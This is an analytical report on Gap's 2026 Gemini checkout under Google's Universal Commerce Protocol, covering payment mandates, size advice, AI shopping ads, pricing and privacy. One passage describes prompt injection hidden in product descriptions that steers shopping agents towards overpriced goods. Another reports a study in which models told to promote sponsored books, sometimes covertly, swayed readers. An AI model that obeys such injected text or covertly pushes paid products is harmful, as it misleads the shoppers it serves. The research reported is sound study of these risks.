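The retailer therefore sees the card type, last four digits and billing address, but not the full card number. It also receives the shopper's name, contact details and delivery address, along with data for its own fraud checks, such as the shopper's IP address and the result of the card's security code check. The processor sees the card number and the amount. The assistant handles the order and the encrypted token.

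UCP's designers wanted to keep raw card details from the assistant. When Gap sells through Gemini, however, Google runs both the assistant and the wallet that stores the card. Google therefore already has the card number, although the arrangement keeps it from Gap and out of the conversation.

Google's token also differs from the one Stripe designed for ChatGPT, which worked for only one merchant and one cart total. PPC Land reported that Google's checkout used the ordinary account numbers of the saved cards. The payment processor Checkout.com also told retailers in *Accept a payment via Google AI* (2026) that it supported only this type of Google Pay payment. Encryption provides most of the protection, because it lets only the intended processor use the token.

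### Who confirms the order

An AI agent may fill the cart and choose the delivery address, but under UCP's standard rule the user has to place the order personally. The agent must hand the session over to a "trusted and deterministic UI", meaning a screen that ordinary software builds from the retailer's data. A language model might misquote a price or describe the wrong colour earlier in the conversation, but this screen shows the $88.99 total that the retailer sent. Shoppers need to read the screen before pressing the button to catch such mistakes.

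UCP makes an exception if the retailer and the assistant support mandates under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user has authorised. The retailer and the payment processor can check it when nobody is there to press a button.

With AP2, the retailer first signs the terms of the order, including the total of 8899. After the user consents, the platform creates a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. The checkout mandate contains a hash, a short string calculated from the order. If someone changed 8899 to 9899, the hash would change, and the retailer would notice the mismatch. The payment mandate authorises the charge for that order only, so a thief could not use it to pay for another one. The retailer checks the checkout mandate, and the processor checks the payment mandate.

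The signatures would prove very little if the AI agent could freely use the user's signing key, because it could then approve its own purchases. In the January specification, signing takes place on a "non-agentic surface", separate from the agent.

A valid mandate doesn't guarantee that the agent chose well. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that instructions hidden in web pages and other text can manipulate AI agents, an attack known as prompt injection. A dishonest seller could hide one in a product description to steer an agent towards its overpriced jeans. If the price stayed within the user's limit, the order could pass every check, because the signatures protect the order's terms, not the agent's reasoning. A price limit or a list of approved shops would reduce the damage.

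The UCP specification makes AP2 optional, so Handa and Gupta overstated what UCP requires when they wrote at launch that "Every authorization is backed by cryptographic proof of user consent." In Google's sample purchase, the shopper presses "Pay with GPay" and Google sends the retailer a payment token without any mandate. This is probably sufficient for a purchase like the one Gap describes, in which the shopper is present, but it gives the retailer weaker evidence if the shopper later denies placing the order.

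### Carts, live stock and later versions

On 19 March 2026, Google announced additions to UCP that addressed some of the weaknesses retailers had found in ChatGPT's checkout. A new Cart capability lets an agent collect several items from one shop before the shopper commits to buying. Sessions could already hold more than one item, but a cart is better suited to someone who is still deciding. Shopify advises developers to make changes in the cart, where it allows more frequent requests, and to open a checkout only when the buyer is ready.

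Another addition, Catalog, lets an assistant retrieve current prices, stock and product variants from the retailer. An assistant could use it to check the jeans before recommending them. This would catch many sold-out sizes before the checkout does, but a size could still sell out after the check.

Google also promoted identity linking, which can carry member benefits into the assistant. The shopper logs in with the retailer and authorizes the assistant to act for the account, without revealing the password. The January specification had already listed identity linking as a standard capability. By March it was in the stable version, while Cart and Catalog were drafts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands UCP With Cart, Catalog, Onboarding*.

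UCP now also has rules for member benefits that the retailer has not yet verified. Suppose the shopper in the invented order says they belong to a loyalty programme with free shipping. The retailer can show a provisional total of 8199, but it has to confirm the membership, for instance through the linked account, before it completes the order. If it can't, it returns an error, and the total goes back to 8899 once the assistant withdraws the claim. Loyalty benefits are still on UCP's list of upcoming priorities, so retailers may have to work out some details themselves.

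UCP identifies its versions by date. UCP's *Announcements* (2026) list releases on 11 January, 23 January, 8 April and 25 August, and no newer version had appeared by 22 November. An index on the same website lists only the first three as stable. The index is probably out of date, because the August version appears among the ordinary releases and Shopify has added support for it to its merchants' online stores. The specification for hotel bookings, which followed on 25 September, is a draft.

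The August release concerned groceries and payments more than clothes. Agents can now order food by weight and find a shop's opening hours, as Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes* reported. The release also added a common method for banks' identity checks and support for paying in instalments or with several payment methods. Some changes, including a new structure for delivery data, were incompatible with earlier versions, so retailers that used those parts had to revise their systems before upgrading.

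In mid-October, Google's guide for retailers still described the April version, not the August one. In January, retailers had to accept older versions automatically. Now an assistant and a retailer have to use the same version, unless the retailer's profile lists older ones that it still accepts. A retailer that switched to the August version without listing April could have cut itself off from Google's checkout.

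### Does UCP give merchants more control?

Gap's technology chief, Sven Gerjets, has argued that UCP gives merchants more control, while ACP was built more for discovery. But ACP began as a way to complete purchases, and OpenAI extended it to product discovery only in March 2026. UCP also began with checkout, and its Catalog capability was added as a draft that same month. Gerjets's description of ACP does fit what OpenAI was mainly using it for by the time Gap announced its deal.

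The two standards give merchants more similar control than he implies. Under both, the merchant keeps the checkout session, sets the total, charges the card and remains the merchant of record. Either would give a retailer much the same protection against an assistant inventing a discount or selling an unavailable size.

UCP does more to handle orders that don't fit a standard form. It defines how a shopper moves to the retailer's website partway through a purchase, and it lets a retailer display its own checkout inside the assistant. It also has detailed rules for how assistants must present charges and warnings. Identity linking lets retailers recognise their members. These are substantial advantages for a company with four brands, frequent promotions and a large loyalty programme, and they make Gerjets's preference understandable.

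A specification only determines what a retailer and an assistant can exchange. ACP's sessions could hold several items, but ChatGPT sold them one at a time. UCP has an extension for discount codes, but Google's sample checkout doesn't use it, and retailers need Google's approval to embed their own checkout. Gap's control over its checkout in Gemini therefore depends heavily on which parts of UCP Google chooses to support. Neither protocol lets a retailer decide whether the assistant recommends its products.

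## March 2026: what Gap announced

Gap made its announcement on 24 March 2026 at Shoptalk Spring, a retail technology conference in Las Vegas. It said it would support Google's protocol so that shoppers could buy clothes in a conversation, and would offer them size advice from Bold Metrics. In its press release, Gap Inc. (2026) presented these as ways to make it easier to choose a size and pay online.

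The release contains few practical terms. Gerjets, Gap's technology chief, gave more in an interview with CNBC and in a talk at the conference. The details below come from that interview, the trade publication CX Dive's coverage of the talk, and Chain Store Age.

| Term | What Gap planned |
|---|---|
| Brands | Old Navy, Gap, Banana Republic and Athleta |
| Place of sale | The Gemini app and AI Mode |
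| Product details | Gap supplies them |
| Payment | Google Pay at first |
| Delivery | Gap ships the order |
| Loyalty programme | No member accounts or points at first |
| Launch date | None given |

The lack of loyalty accounts conflicts somewhat with Gerjets's statement to the conference that Gap wanted to "maintain the relationship" with its customers, which meant more than letting an anonymous person click a buy button. In the first version, an Encore member would be fairly close to anonymous. Gap would learn the shopper's name and email address from the order and could look for a matching account afterwards, but the shopper would earn no points. Google had promoted account linking under UCP only five days earlier, so Gap may not have had time to add it.

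### When it would start

The trade press disagreed about whether people could already buy Gap's clothes in Gemini. MediaPost's *Gap Becomes First Retailer To Launch AI Checkout In Google Gemini* reported that they could "starting today", citing Gap's website. RetailDetail's *Gap first to offer checkout via Google’s Gemini AI platform* (2026) reported that customers could order "starting now".

Gap's release supports neither report. Gap wrote that customers "will be able to" buy in Gemini and AI Mode, and gave no date. CX Dive and Retail TouchPoints' *Gap Dives into AI Commerce with Checkout on Google Gemini* (2026) both expected the service "soon". CNBC reported that Gap was still testing the checkout and expected to launch it "imminently". Since CNBC had spoken to Gerjets and its account fits the release, the two "today" reports were almost certainly wrong.

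The confusion is understandable, because Google's checkout already existed for other sellers. Google's support page *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps* describes a "Buy" button beside eligible products from "select merchants" in the web version of Gemini. Shoppers need an address and a payment method saved in their Google account. Gap still had to connect its own systems and check that they handled orders correctly.

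### What "first" covers

The claim that Gap was first comes from CNBC, which found that Gap's main competitors had announced nothing similar. Gap did not make the claim in its release. Quartz and PYMNTS's *Gap Teams With Google for Agentic Clothing Shopping* both repeated it and credited CNBC, so they add no independent support.

MediaPost's headline wrongly called Gap the first *retailer* to launch checkout in Gemini. Google had written in February that American shoppers were starting to get checkout for Etsy and Wayfair in AI Mode and Gemini, with Shopify, Target and Walmart "coming soon". Walmart had presented its plans for Gemini on 11 January at the National Retail Federation's annual conference in New York, according to Axios' *Walmart expands AI-powered shopping with Google Gemini* (2026). Under that plan, shoppers would finish their purchases in Walmart's own checkout environment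 (Retail Dive, 2026), so the design may have differed from Gap's. Digital Commerce 360 wrote that Gap was following Best Buy, Wayfair and others in adopting UCP, and did not claim that Gap was first.

Gap was not the first clothing brand to be named. On 11 January, Shopify wrote in *The agentic commerce platform* (2026) that Gymshark and Everlane would soon sell directly in AI Mode and Gemini. On the day of Gap's announcement, Shopify was still describing direct selling on Google as coming soon. Gymshark makes gym clothes and Everlane sells everyday basics, so both compete with parts of Gap's business. The claim therefore depends on the word "major", since both brands are much smaller than Gap and were joining through Shopify's general arrangement with Google.

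It also depends on the word "Google". In January, Microsoft's *Conversations that convert* listed Urban Outfitters and Anthropologie, two well-known American fashion chains owned by the retail group URBN, among the sellers for the launch of checkout in the Copilot assistant. According to Stripe's *The three biggest agentic commerce trends from NRF 2026*, URBN had also signed up for the payments company's tools for selling through AI agents, along with Coach, Kate Spade and Revolve. Having the tools doesn't prove that a brand was taking orders in a chat, but it does show that large fashion companies were preparing for it before Gap's announcement.

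Gap was thus the first large fashion company known to have announced checkout inside Google's assistants. The order of announcements is only weak evidence of which companies had working technology.

### Gerjets's reasons for moving early

"It's not just keyword search anymore, right? It's conversations," Gerjets told CNBC. He said Gap had to be relevant to those conversations. RetailDetail gave the example of someone who asks for outfit tips for a wedding or a job interview. That person hasn't named a brand and may never think of Gap unless the assistant suggests it.

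This is a good reason to give Google detailed product information but a weaker one to add a checkout, because a buy button helps only after the assistant has shown the product. Gap could have improved its product data and still sent shoppers to its website to pay. The case for checkout has to be that some people who would have given up on the way to the website will buy in the conversation instead.

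Gerjets also told the Shoptalk audience that there was a "first mover advantage", since a company that waited for the technology to settle would have to start from scratch. He wanted Gap to have a say in how the protocols develop. UCP is open to any retailer and Google was already simplifying the process of joining, so a competitor could have the same button within months. Gap might keep an advantage in experience, such as knowing which product details lead an assistant to pick the right pair of jeans. The value of that experience depends on how quickly the assistants change, since lessons from one version may not apply to the next.

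The plan was not a rescue attempt for a failing online shop. In the last quarter of Gap's 2025 financial year, which included the Christmas season, its online sales rose 5% while store sales were flat, MediaPost reported. Online orders made up 42% of net sales of $4.2 billion, or nearly $1.8 billion. (The declines in online sales came in the two quarters after that.)

Gap published no sales target for the checkout. Gerjets promised only "measurable value over time" from the company's AI work as a whole, and described Gap as "learning, testing, failing, pivoting, adjusting every day". He said many AI products in shops struck him as "kitschy", and that Gap was asking whether customers would find a new tool valuable and actually use it. That was a sensible question, because OpenAI had withdrawn its own checkout less than three weeks before.

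### How the size advice works

The size tool is a product of Bold Metrics, a San Francisco company that has worked on clothing sizes for more than 14 years, although CNBC described it as one that Gap had built. Bold Metrics (2026) launched it as the Agentic Sizing Protocol on 23 March, the day before Gap's announcement, with Gap as a launch partner. Unlike UCP, the protocol is proprietary, but Bold Metrics offers it to other brands, so it gives Gap at most a head start.

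A shopper starts by asking an assistant something like "What size should I get?" The assistant calls Bold Metrics' system and asks the shopper a few questions in ordinary conversation. Mastercard's *Bold Metrics*, a page for the payment company's business partners, says the system needs four to six answers. Shoppers don't need a photograph, body scan or tape measure, according to Bold Metrics' *The Missing Piece in Agentic Commerce*.

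A machine-learning model uses these answers to predict more than 50 body measurements, a set that Bold Metrics calls a "digital twin". This works because body measurements are related. Tall people tend to have longer legs, and the heavier of two people of the same height usually has the larger waist. A model that has learned such patterns from many bodies can estimate a leg length that nobody has measured. But the estimate describes a typical person who would give those answers, and two people of the same height and weight can need quite different trousers.

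The system then compares the predicted body with data about the garment. A slim shirt and a loose one may both be labeled medium, so the same shopper may need different sizes in them. The assistant receives a recommended size and comments on how it should fit at different points, such as "slightly snug in the waist". The recommendation can also account for preferences. Bold Metrics gives the example of someone who wants a jacket loose enough in the chest to wear over a sweater. The system detects unusual measurements and gives fallback guidance for them.

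For example, if the model predicts that a shopper has a 34-inch waist and the jeans come with waists of 33.5 and 34.5 inches, the assistant might say that the smaller pair would be slightly snug and the larger slightly loose, and let the shopper decide. This is more useful than just recommending "size 34", because the right size depends on taste as well as measurements.

But the advice can only be as good as the prediction. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one inch, and the sizes are one inch apart. Even if a shopper's waist is exactly in the middle of a size's range, the prediction would fall within that range only about 38% of the time. If the sizes were two inches apart, that would rise to about 68%. The same model would therefore give better advice on loose T-shirts that come in a few sizes than on fitted jeans that come in many. These errors are invented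 too, and Bold Metrics included no error rate in its launch material. It did publish totals, including more than 300 million digital twins, but these measure how much the technology has been used, not its accuracy.

### Getting the advice into the chat

Bold Metrics designed the protocol to work with any assistant. A developer can connect it through an ordinary programming interface or the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools. The retailer identifies itself with an encrypted token, so the AI model never sees the retailer's login details. Replies are short, partly for speed. Morgan Linton, Bold Metrics' chief technology officer, said "every second of delay drives abandonment".

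Someone still has to connect the sizing tool to each assistant, and for Gemini that would presumably require Google's cooperation. Gap promised size advice in "conversational experiences" but did not name Gemini in that part of its release. Google's newly announced additions to UCP did not include a way to request size advice. Gap announced the tool alongside the Gemini checkout, so it was easy to assume that the two would work together from the start.

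CX Dive described a somewhat different process, in which customers would first set up a size profile with Gap and could later ask an assistant which trousers would fit them. A saved profile would spare them from answering the same questions for every purchase. But using it would require a link between the assistant and the shopper's Gap account, and the first version of Gap's checkout had no member accounts. Asking the questions in each chat would avoid this problem but make the conversation longer.

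### Clothing returns and the evidence

Size advice matters to a retailer mainly because people send back clothes that don't fit. Retailers estimated that customers would return 19.3% of online sales in 2025, according to Chain Store Age's *NRF* (2025). That figure covers all kinds of goods. The return rate for clothing is probably higher, since online shoppers can't try it on, but rates vary enormously between shops and products. DHL's *Reverse Logistics Goes From Cost Center to Competitive Edge* (2026) mentions return rates of 90% for some apparel, but that is an extreme, and DHL earns money from handling returns, so 19.3% is the safer starting point for Gap.

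The National Retail Federation's *Consumers Expected to Return Nearly $850 Billion in Merchandise in 2025* (2025) reports that retailers expected 15.8% of all retail sales, including purchases in stores, to be returned, for a total of $849.9 billion. MediaPost mistakenly attached that total to the 19.3%, as if it covered only online purchases.

Bold Metrics says in *Enrich Agentic Commerce with the Power of Body Data* that its technology reduces fit-related returns by 17% on average. If customers returned 19.3% of $1 million in online orders, or $193,000, and 60% of those returns were due to poor fit (an invented share), the fit-related returns would be worth about $116,000. A 17% reduction would prevent nearly $20,000 of returns and lower the overall return rate to about 17.3%. A large retailer would welcome that saving across all its online orders, but if the reduction applied only to purchases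 in AI conversations, the saving would be tiny until many people shopped that way.

There are good reasons to doubt that Gap would see the same reduction. The figure comes from Bold Metrics, which sells the tool. The company published it in the same week it launched the version for AI agents, so the results must come mostly or entirely from its earlier products on retailers' websites. Bold Metrics also attributes the results to "solution engagement", which suggests it looked at shoppers who used the tool. People who take the trouble to answer questions about their bodies may be more careful buyers who would have returned fewer clothes anyway. This problem is worse for the fourfold increase in conversion rates listed on the same page, because someone who asks for a size has usually half decided to buy.

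A convincing test would offer size advice to a random half of shoppers and compare returns between the two halves, counting shoppers who ignored the offer. Gap did not mention such a test in March. Gerjets predicted that the partnership would "really move the needle" for customers, but he gave no figures from a trial. Better size advice should prevent some returns, but how many it would prevent at Gap was unknown.

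### What Sephora and Shopify chose

On the day of Gap's announcement, other companies were taking different approaches in ChatGPT. Walmart, for example, was bringing its assistant Sparky into it. Axios saw a split among retailers over who should control the checkout, with Gap on one side and companies such as Walmart on the other.

Sephora (2026), the cosmetics chain, launched an app in ChatGPT as a US pilot. Users can ask it for product recommendations, such as a foundation for dry skin. Those who link their account with Beauty Insider, Sephora's loyalty programme, get suggestions that reflect their saved preferences and can use rewards and benefits such as free shipping and samples. Sephora planned to add payment inside the app later.

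Sephora began with loyalty and left checkout for later, while Gap did the opposite. Starting with loyalty has an advantage for products that depend on personal details, because a customer's profile can improve the advice before they buy. This applies to clothes too, and a Gap member's saved sizes and past orders would be useful in much the same way. Starting with checkout lets Gap test directly whether people will buy clothes in a chat at all. If both companies carried out their plans in full, the difference would largely disappear.

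Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, posted a LinkedIn video that day showing the replacement for Instant Checkout for Shopify merchants, in which shoppers pay in the merchant's own online store. A Shopify representative told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the store opens inside the ChatGPT app on a phone and in a separate browser tab on a computer. Retail TouchPoints' *AI Shopping Update* (2026) reported that merchants keep their own branding, pricing rules and payment methods and pay no extra fee.

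Shopify, however, was preparing to let the same merchants sell directly in Gemini and AI Mode through an embedded checkout, and it was adding a similar arrangement in Copilot. Its choice depended partly on what each assistant offered, since OpenAI had just given up its checkout while Google and Microsoft were expanding theirs. Meta was moving in the same direction as Google that week, with a one-tap checkout for people who click on ads in Facebook and Instagram. Gap's decision was unusual for a fashion company, but several other companies also thought shoppers might pay somewhere other than a retailer's website.

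## Who controls what shoppers see, pay and reveal

When Gap sells a pair of jeans inside Gemini, it sets the price and remains the merchant of record. Google decides whether the shopper sees the jeans, and it holds the conversation that led the shopper to them.

### From the product feed to the answer

Gap's product feed supplies the Shopping Graph, Google's database of items for sale. In January Pichai said the database held more than 50 billion listings and that Google refreshed over 2 billion of them every hour. When someone asks for black jeans that suit a tall person, Google's assistants search this database, pick a few listings and describe them.

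Gap can use its product data to influence which of its items Gemini matches to a shopper's request. In May 2026 Google introduced "conversational attributes", which let retailers describe products in the way people ask about them, according to Google's *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026). Google explains on its help page for merchants that a listing needs the `native_commerce` attribute to show a "Buy" button. A retailer could therefore sell basic T-shirts in the chat and keep its new collection for its own website.

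In its guidance on the checkout, Google gives no ranking formula and doesn't explain whether a product with a "Buy" button ranks higher than one without. OpenAI had at least acknowledged that Instant Checkout affected how it ranked merchants selling the same item. In a letter to Pichai, the American senator Elizabeth Warren asked how Google would weigh products from its UCP partners against everyone else's (Warren, 2026). If the button did improve a product's ranking, retailers would have to add it to keep their place.

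Google is also giving brands a report that compares their "share of voice" in its AI products with that of similar brands. The report could show Gap that Gemini mentions a competitor more often, but Gap would still have to guess why.

Checking by hand is unreliable because the answers vary. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*). The recommended products often changed between repetitions. When Gemini recommended a product, it asked a clarifying question 94% of the time. It expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick would be", only 7% of the time, compared with 79% for ChatGPT. The researchers used logged-out sessions in the Netherlands, so a signed-in American with a long search history may see different results.

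### Where advertising comes in

AI Mode carries ads, and Gap already uses one kind. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) names Gap among the brands in Direct Offers, a pilot that began in January and shows discounts to people exploring products in AI Mode. In May, Google added its UCP checkout to these offers, so a shopper can see a promotion and buy the item in the same place.

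Google was also testing ads that are harder to distinguish from the answer. A "Highlighted Answer" ad appears within a list of AI Mode's recommendations. In a "Conversational Discovery" ad, Gemini writes text to fit the shopper's question. Both carry a "Sponsored" label and include Gemini's explanation of the product. Google calls this explanation "independent", though it is part of a paid ad.

Retailers have less say over the wording of AI Mode ads than of ordinary ads. According to Adam (2026), in *How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce*, Google builds the ads from the Merchant Center feed instead of having advertisers write them.

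*Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes what a shopper saw after asking about golf shoes in November. The answer ended with questions about width and spikes. Below it, a sponsored block worded like the assistant's own advice showed four pairs from "local retailers", though only two of them showed a location. The answer's source cards led to Google's own product entries, which also listed more sponsored shops.

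When Google extended ads to follow-up questions in the United States, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported that the company had promised clear labels. The labels are not always clear. *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a test in which results appeared under the words "Sponsored" and "All products". Schwartz, who writes about search engines for a living, couldn't tell whether the second group included paid listings.

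The Gemini app has no such ads yet. Google's head of global ads said in December 2025 that there were no current plans, but by April another executive was open to the idea. In December 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that Google was hiring an engineering director to build ads into the app. The job involves models that combine clues from several messages to work out when a user may want to buy something. After the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked about the listing, Google changed "Ads" in the job title to "Monetization" and left the description unchanged.

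### How AI agents choose between products

Outsiders can't inspect Google's ranking, but researchers have tested how AI models choose from a set of products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They told each model to buy one item for a typical person. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly assigning positions and labels and making small random changes to prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because the changes were random, the researchers could measure how each one affected the models' choices.

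The researchers then fitted a standard statistical model of choice, in which each product has a score, U, and its probability of selection is e^U divided by the sum of e^U for all eight products. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a "Sponsored" label lowered the score by 0.263, which multiplies the product's odds by about 0.77. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111, and the label reduces these to 0.085, or a 7.9% chance.

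The table shows the same calculation for other changes, each starting from 10%. Allouah and colleagues reported the results in the first three rows, and the last two rows follow from their estimates.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
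| Price higher by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The shop's own endorsement, an "Overall Pick" label, had the largest effect on Gemini's choices. A seller with that label could have charged 138% more without being chosen less often. Advertising can help a product by buying it a better position, but it also adds a "sponsored" label, which hurts it. For Gemini these effects nearly cancelled out. A product with a 10% share of Gemini's choices would rise to just under 11% if it became sponsored and moved to the top row.

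Position also mattered when the models received a ranked list of product data instead of a web page, which is closer to how an assistant reads a catalogue. Gemini favoured the third place, while the other two models favoured the first. Telling the models to ignore position did not help much. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom, so a seller could suddenly lose orders without changing anything.

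Sellers can respond by rewriting their descriptions. When an AI model rewrote one product's text to appeal to the buying agent, Gemini chose that product 4.8 percentage points more often on average. Most of the gain came from a few products, including a phone case that Gemini chose 23.6 points more often. Three quarters of the rewrites across the three models made no statistically significant difference.

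Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what sales phrases are worth. They showed models two equally good products, added a phrase such as "Only a few left in stock" to one, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials, six of the tested conditions looked equally powerful when prices were the same, each winning at least 95% of the choices. But the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.12 to about $15 on a $69.95 pair of jeans. The models also tended to favour whichever product came first, and only the platform can give a product that position.

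These experiments apply only partly to Gap. Allouah and colleagues tested models that Google and its competitors have since replaced, and Buecheler and colleagues didn't test any Google models. Neither team included clothes among its products. Their agents also made the final choice alone, whereas a Gap customer in Gemini sees several suggestions and decides.

### How people respond to a chat that sells

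In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chat with one of five AI models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

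| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

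(The last column is the average share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were. People who noticed nothing count as zero.)

Moving from search to chat made little difference while the descriptions stayed neutral, and the gap between the first two rows could be chance. Persuasive wording had a much larger effect, and labels, Google's main safeguard, did not significantly reduce it. Google has not said that it tells Gemini to push sponsored products, so the 61% shows what such a system could do, not what AI Mode does now. But when Gemini writes an ad's text to suit one person's question, the ad is closer to the third row than a traditional shopping ad is.

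Shoppers may be able to counter an assistant's bias towards sponsored products by asking for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that this short request removed the bias in all twelve models tested, except for harmful products. But few shoppers are likely to know to ask, and the request doesn't change which products the assistant retrieves.

### Who sets the price

Gap's system calculates every price and total, and it can adjust them for a particular person. Pichai described new-member prices, offers based on a returning customer's past purchases, and suggested additions at checkout, which raise the bill without changing any price. The offers for returning customers require the retailer to recognise the account. Gap planned to start without member accounts, so new-member prices and returning-customer offers would have been of little use to it at launch.

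Lindsay Owens, who runs the consumer economics group Groundwork Collaborative, criticized the plan immediately, citing a line in UCP's roadmap about "upsells based on user context". Warren repeated the criticism online, then sent her letter on 3 February with twelve questions and a deadline of 17 February. Google had replied to the first round of criticism in public posts, which Search Engine Journal's *Google* quotes.

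| Objection | Google's reply in January |
|---|---|
| Google could analyse chats to overcharge people (Owens) | Merchants may not show higher prices on Google than on their own sites |
| "Upselling" means tricking people into spending more (Owens, Warren) | It means showing premium options that may interest them |
| Special offers could lead to a different price for each person (Warren) | Direct Offers can only lower a price or add extras such as free shipping |
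| Google could merge chats with data from Gmail, Maps and retailers (Warren) | None quoted |
| Retailers' AI agents could keep prices high without an explicit agreement (Warren) | None quoted |

Google's rule on prices protects shoppers and rules out the crudest version of the accusation, in which jeans cost $70 on Gap's website and $80 in Gemini. The rule predates Gap's Gemini checkout; Google already suspended merchants who changed their prices at checkout, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026).

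Google's rules don't rule out personalised prices. Suppose a retailer lists jeans at $80 everywhere and offers 25% off only to people who seem likely to leave without buying. One shopper pays $60 and another $80. The retailer has kept both rules, because neither shopper pays more than the website's price and every offer lowers a price. But if it had charged everyone $70 before, the second shopper is $10 worse off. Charging people different prices is an old practice (student discounts do it), but a long conversation may reveal far more about what someone will pay than a student card does. None of this shows that Gap or Google sets prices this way.

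Warren's worry about collusion is more speculative. UCP's checkout messages pass between an assistant and one retailer, so they don't show Gap what a competitor charges. Retailers can already read each other's prices online, and pricing software could respond to those prices with or without UCP.

### What Gap learns and what Google keeps

Gap receives the contact details it needs to fill the order, but the order messages described in Google's developer guide do not include the shopper's conversation with Gemini. Gap would learn that someone bought black jeans in a long size, but not that the shopper had a job interview on Friday or turned down two other brands.

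Gap may learn even less about shoppers who don't buy. In October Google encouraged people to upload a photo of themselves with screenshots of clothes, so that Gemini could show them wearing the outfit. Rijo (2026), in *Google shows Gemini fitting shoppers into outfits built from screenshots*, found no sign that Google would tell the shop. A shopper could try on a Gap jacket this way and reject it without Gap knowing.

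Google has the shopper's conversation with Gemini. According to *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More* (Kenney, 2026), Google says it uses Gemini data to provide, maintain and personalise its services, measure their performance, communicate with customers and protect users. These purposes are broad enough to cover most uses a company might have for a conversation about clothes.

Google also loosened its privacy policy, which used to rule out personalised ads based on the contents of Gmail, Drive and Photos. On 16 October 2026 it added an exception for people who choose to make that data available to other Google services, as MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026) shows by comparing the two versions. According to Osmundson's *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (2026), the change lets Google use insights from these connected apps to shape ads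 in AI Mode. It applies only after users connect the apps through a feature called Personal Intelligence, as Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search Could Be* (2026) reports.

This could matter to Gap because shops send order confirmations by email. If a customer has connected Gmail, Google could in principle learn what the customer bought, even on Gap's own website, and use that to choose ads, including ads for Gap's competitors.

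Warren also objected to how shoppers would give permission when they link a store account to the assistant. She quoted UCP's documentation as saying that the choice of specific data "should be hidden in the consent screen". A single permission is easier to read than a long list, but the shopper must accept everything or nothing.

### What Google earns

Google has not announced a commission on sales through its checkout. Its help page for merchants lists no fee, and Shopify merchants paid none for selling through Gemini, though they did pay one for selling through ChatGPT.

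Google can afford this because it earns money earlier, when retailers pay to be seen. It has good reason to sell more advertising. In October Alphabet told investors that AI Mode earned less than ordinary search and that this had weighed on revenue. Its remedy was to bring ads in AI Mode "to more users and more queries", according to Rijo.

Advertising can make a sale expensive even when the retailer pays no commission. If, hypothetically, a retailer paid 45 cents for each click on an ad and 3% of those clicks led to an order, the advertising would cost $15 per order, about six times OpenAI's 4% fee on a $60 pair of jeans. The comparison is a little unfair, since a retailer might also buy ads in ChatGPT on top of the fee, and Gap pays nothing for an order that begins with an unpaid recommendation. But if sponsored products push the unpaid ones further down the answer, retailers may have to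 buy ads to keep the same number of orders.

If Google introduced a commission, its pricing rule would prevent Gap from recovering the money by charging more in Gemini than on its own website. Gap would have to accept a smaller profit, raise prices everywhere or leave Gemini.

### Regulators so far

Warren's letter requests information and has no legal force. By early December 2026 the dispute had not led to any widely reported lawsuit or enforcement action against Google's checkout or Gap's use of it. American law against deceptive advertising applies to AI assistants as it does to other media, so an unlabelled ad in a chat could still lead to legal action.

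European regulators have gone further in regulating AI assistants generally. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that on 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI now has to address risks to consumers, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. Google's search engine has the same status. These duties don't directly protect Gap's customers in Gemini, because Google offers the checkout only for products sold in the United States, Canada and Australia.

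### Whether to give up the checkout

Retailers have a reasonable case for joining. They want to be present where people ask for advice, as Gerjets argued, and a saved address and card remove several points at which shoppers might give up on a purchase. Google says this "may help" reduce abandoned baskets. The retailer pays no known commission and remains the seller. Retailers also face pressure from competitors, because some shoppers will choose another brand's jeans if those have a "Buy" button and Gap's have only a link. Each retailer may therefore feel it has to join, even if all of them would prefer to keep customers on their own websites.

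Keeping checkout on its own website lets a retailer sign up a new loyalty member, suggest a matching shirt, or offer a store credit card that rewards repeat purchases. Google Pay leaves little room to offer the card. Gap still gets an email address it can use to write to the customer, but someone who found, compared and paid for jeans in Gemini may well start there again next time and buy another brand.

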